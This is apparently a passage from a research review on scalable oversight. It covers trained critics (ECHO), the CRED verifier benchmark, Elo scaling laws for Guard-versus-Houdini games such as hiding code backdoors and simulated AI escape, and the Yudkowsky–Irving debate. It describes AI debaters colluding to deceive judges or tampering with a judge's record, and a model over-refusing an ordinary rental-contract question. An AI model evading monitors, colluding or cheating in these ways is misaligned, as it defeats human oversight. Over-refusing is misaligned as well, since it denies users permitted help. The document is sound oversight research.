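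Part of the formula has no effect once GRPO compares the critiques, because all eight share the same first attempt and *s*₀ drops out, as it did for the difference reward in Critique-RL. The greater weight on high final scores remains. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the step from 0.9 to 1.0 counts for 63% as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.9, instead of 25% under a plain reward. The formula changes nothing on tasks scored only as pass or fail, so Li and colleagues tested it only on WebShop and SciWorld. Replacing it with the plain difference lowered scores there by 2 to 4 points.

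The critic's access to the official score limits what ECHO can show about oversight. The prompt tells the critic to treat the score as final and to return "none" if it is perfect, so the critic only has to work out why an attempt failed, not whether it did. ECHO can therefore test whether advice stays useful as an agent improves, but not whether a critic keeps catching errors without being told the score.

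### Freezing the critic

To see whether the agent's mistakes change, Li and colleagues ran early, middle and late versions of the agent on the same test tasks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose each failure. On WebShop and DeepSearch, the typical diagnoses shifted substantially from one version to the next. On ALFWorld and SciWorld they also shifted, but some kinds of error persisted throughout.

They then repeated the training with a critic whose weights stayed fixed. The scores are out of 100.

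| Agent and training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no critic | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 |

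ECHO beat the frozen critic in all eight comparisons. On SciWorld, both agents scored 9 to 11 points lower with the frozen critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent followed off-target advice too closely and that the resulting errors built up over a long task. On ALFWorld, the frozen critic trailed ECHO by less than in any other environment, and the 7B agent did better with it than with no critic, so the results don't support their description of ALFWorld as another severe case.

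The timing of the gains on WebShop best fits the idea that a frozen critic becomes stale. The run with the frozen critic did well early in training but then improved more slowly, and ECHO overtook it. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, ECHO performed about as well as training without a critic at first and pulled ahead only later, perhaps because its critic needed time to learn to give useful advice in those environments.

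However, the frozen critic appears to have been the starting model, with no critic training. If so, ECHO's advantage could come from training the critic at all rather than from keeping it up to date. Freezing ECHO's critic halfway through a run while continuing to train the agent would distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

They do report how much the updated critic's advice helped at different stages of training. On WebShop, a new attempt with a critique gained 5.7 points more than a new attempt without one early in training, 4.8 points more midway and 7.3 points more late. On SciWorld the figures were 2.5, 3.2 and 3.4. The advice therefore helped at least as much late in training as early, even though the agent had less room to improve by then. The baseline is weak, though, because an agent that tries again without new information should do no better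 on average than it did the first time. The comparison rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the critiques helped more than a generic hint would have.

The advice also became more specific. On WebShop, a judge model classed 62% of critiques as broad guidance early in training and 9% late in training, while the share that pinpointed a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Once an agent can navigate a shopping site and usually buys the right product, it needs less explanation of how the site works and more help finding the details it overlooked.

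ECHO took 11% to 25% more training time than GRPO without a critic. Training only the critic improved scores much less than training only the agent. Averaged over the four environments, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 7.8. RCO, which trains the critic and keeps the agent fixed, raised this to 20.2, while training only the agent raised it to 70.6 and ECHO raised it to 77.9.

### CRED: newer models on the same errors

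*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) examines the replacement route by measuring how well successive models find errors in economics research. The authors' project had used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating the effects of public policies, far more than they could afford to have people review. They built a codebook of errors called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and a benchmark that measures a verifier's recall, the share of known errors it detects.

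About eighteen months before the September 2026 publication, the first reasoning models caught around 30% of errors. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. The cheapest way to catch half of the errors also cost about 90 times less than a year earlier.

The 99% figure comes from papers with one known error each, which makes verifiers easy to compare because each paper has one clear answer. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error, as real papers may. A verifier that finds a serious flaw may stop checking for others, or may treat a second flaw as part of the first.

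Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran a separate test of precision, the share of reported errors that are real, in which an expert judged which reports were valid. They ran it on Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose a model, so the 99% figure and the precision results come from different models. They also found that verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable to identify papers that could skip human review.

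The benchmark's errors stay the same while the verifiers improve, so it shows that newer models are much better critics of a given set of papers. It doesn't show whether critics keep pace with better generators, for example whether Codex 5.6 Sol would catch the errors in a paper it wrote itself. OpenAI's code reviewer gives some reason to doubt that it would, since cutting the reviewer's token budget hurt detection more on model-written code.

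The verifiers in CRED are general instruction-following models without critic training, whether by revision reward or another method. Their progress suggests that a critic trained from a 2024 model may have lost its advantage over a 2026 model without such training. The steep fall in price makes this more likely, because a cheap small critic is less attractive when a capable large one costs little.

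### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

None of these experiments relates a critic's success to the size of the gap between it and the generator. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to do this with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to predict who will win. In their games, a "Guard" tries to detect or stop bad behavior and a "Houdini" tries to get away with it. If their ratings at the game are *G* and *H*, the Guard wins with probability

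1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Houdini rated 400 points higher cuts it to 9%.

Engels and colleagues fitted each model's separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini to its general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. Arena ratings come from people's votes between models' answers, and a 400-point gap means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The fitted curve for skill at a game is flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps.

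The slopes of those lines determine whether oversight gets easier or harder as both sides improve. In a debate game, a judge read two models' arguments for opposite answers to a question. Stronger judges found the truth more often, but stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In a coding game, the Houdini had to hide a malicious function in a program that still passed its tests, and the Guard had to spot it. Here, the Houdini's success rose steeply with general ability, while the Guard's hardly rose.

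Stronger models had an advantage in this game because they were more likely to write a hidden function that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the Guard than those of weaker models, so this advantage should disappear once every model can write one. The backdoors were also simple, often obvious to a person, and contained in one file, which makes the game weak evidence about sabotage spread across a large codebase.

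Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both skills rise one point for each point of general ability. Direct oversight across a 400-point gap then succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and the overall chance rises to 58%. With four 100-point steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but the overall chance falls to 52% because more steps can fail.

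For their four games, the estimates at a 400-point gap already assume the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

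Most of debate's apparent lead comes from chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The estimated success rates generally fall further for gaps larger than 400 points.

The numbers depend on straight lines fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, and on games in which prompts told one side to deceive. Nobody trained the Guards for their role, so a good critic-training method could raise a Guard's line or make it steeper, and repeating the analysis would show which. A higher line would help the Guard by the same amount against every generator, and only a steeper line would help it more as both models improve. Engels and colleagues call for tests in more realistic settings, such as training from human feedback.

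### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky has warned for decades that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic. Irving coauthored the 2018 paper that proposed debate as a method of oversight, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research organization. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superintelligence is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors." Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

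In an interview with 80,000 Hours the same year, Irving said that no oversight method now in use definitely works at scale, and gave several reasons why weaker overseers might fail. Irving's disagreement therefore doesn't rest on confidence in current critics.

In the board game Go, a model trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving reported having to resist the same bad habits after playing too many weak opponents. Similarly, when a fixed critic supplies the training reward, the generator eventually learns what the critic misses. This is a stronger claim than staleness, in which the critic fails because the generator's errors have changed for reasons other than training against it.

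Updating the critic would solve the Go problem, but it may not solve another, which Irving calls obfuscated arguments. In experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the physics. Barnes found several ways to win dishonestly and fixed all but one. A dishonest debater could present a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out.

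Several of the critics trained so far would fail in the same situation. DeepSeek's meta-verifier and RLAC's validator both require a critic to name a fault that can be confirmed, so a critic with a well-founded suspicion but no specific fault to report gets no reward. Making the critic as capable as the generator doesn't remove the problem, since neither debater could find the flaw. Irving expects that any method of scalable oversight has a good chance of running into this problem beyond the level at which people can supervise reliably, and knows of no good solution.

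Irving also doubts that today's experiments reveal much about stronger models. Human debaters can exchange arguments for hours, but current models lose accuracy after a few turns. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models should generalize better. Irving agreed that they might, but said developers shouldn't rely on this as much as they do. He mentioned a recent Claude model that had refused to answer an ordinary question about a rental contract, treating it as a possible cyberattack.

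Irving is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that research could still find methods that work. One approach is to describe a superintelligent model mathematically and prove, in a simplified setting, that one oversight method succeeds and another fails. Another hope is that a model that starts out close enough to good behavior will help supervise its own further training and continue to behave well. Irving doesn't claim that either will work, and thinks AI development should slow down now.

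Proofs of this kind usually assume that the models follow the rules. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. A model that plans well enough to win a debate might also find ways to cheat, for instance by tampering with the record of the judge's decision. A better critic wouldn't prevent that, so the case for oversight also depends on containing the models.

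Paul Christiano, who coauthored the debate paper with Irving and now heads the Alignment Research Center, expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But according to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### How old the generators are

Experiments with trained critics mostly use generators much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The table lists the most capable generator paired with each critic or advisor.

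| System | Generator | Generator's release |
|---|---|---|
| RCO | Llama-3-70B | 2024 |
| CTRL | GPT-4o | 2024 |
| Critique-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 |
| ECHO | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B | 2024 and 2025 |
| TAIScore | Qwen3-8B | 2025 |
| Debate training | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | 2025 |
| Advisor of Asawa and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 2025 |
| AdviSD | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 |

GPT-4o was more than two years old by late 2026, and much can change in less time than that. In CRED, recall rose from 30% to 99% in under a year and a half. The small Qwen models were far from the frontier even when they were released, and the best models now prove conjectures that had been open for more than a century. The errors a 7-billion-parameter model makes on competition problems may have little in common with the errors that remain in those proofs.

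The larger models in the two advisor studies are the closest to current models, and small trained advisors still helped them. But both studies measured only the larger model's task performance, not the share of its errors that the advisor could detect. Neither study followed one advisor through several generations of the larger model.
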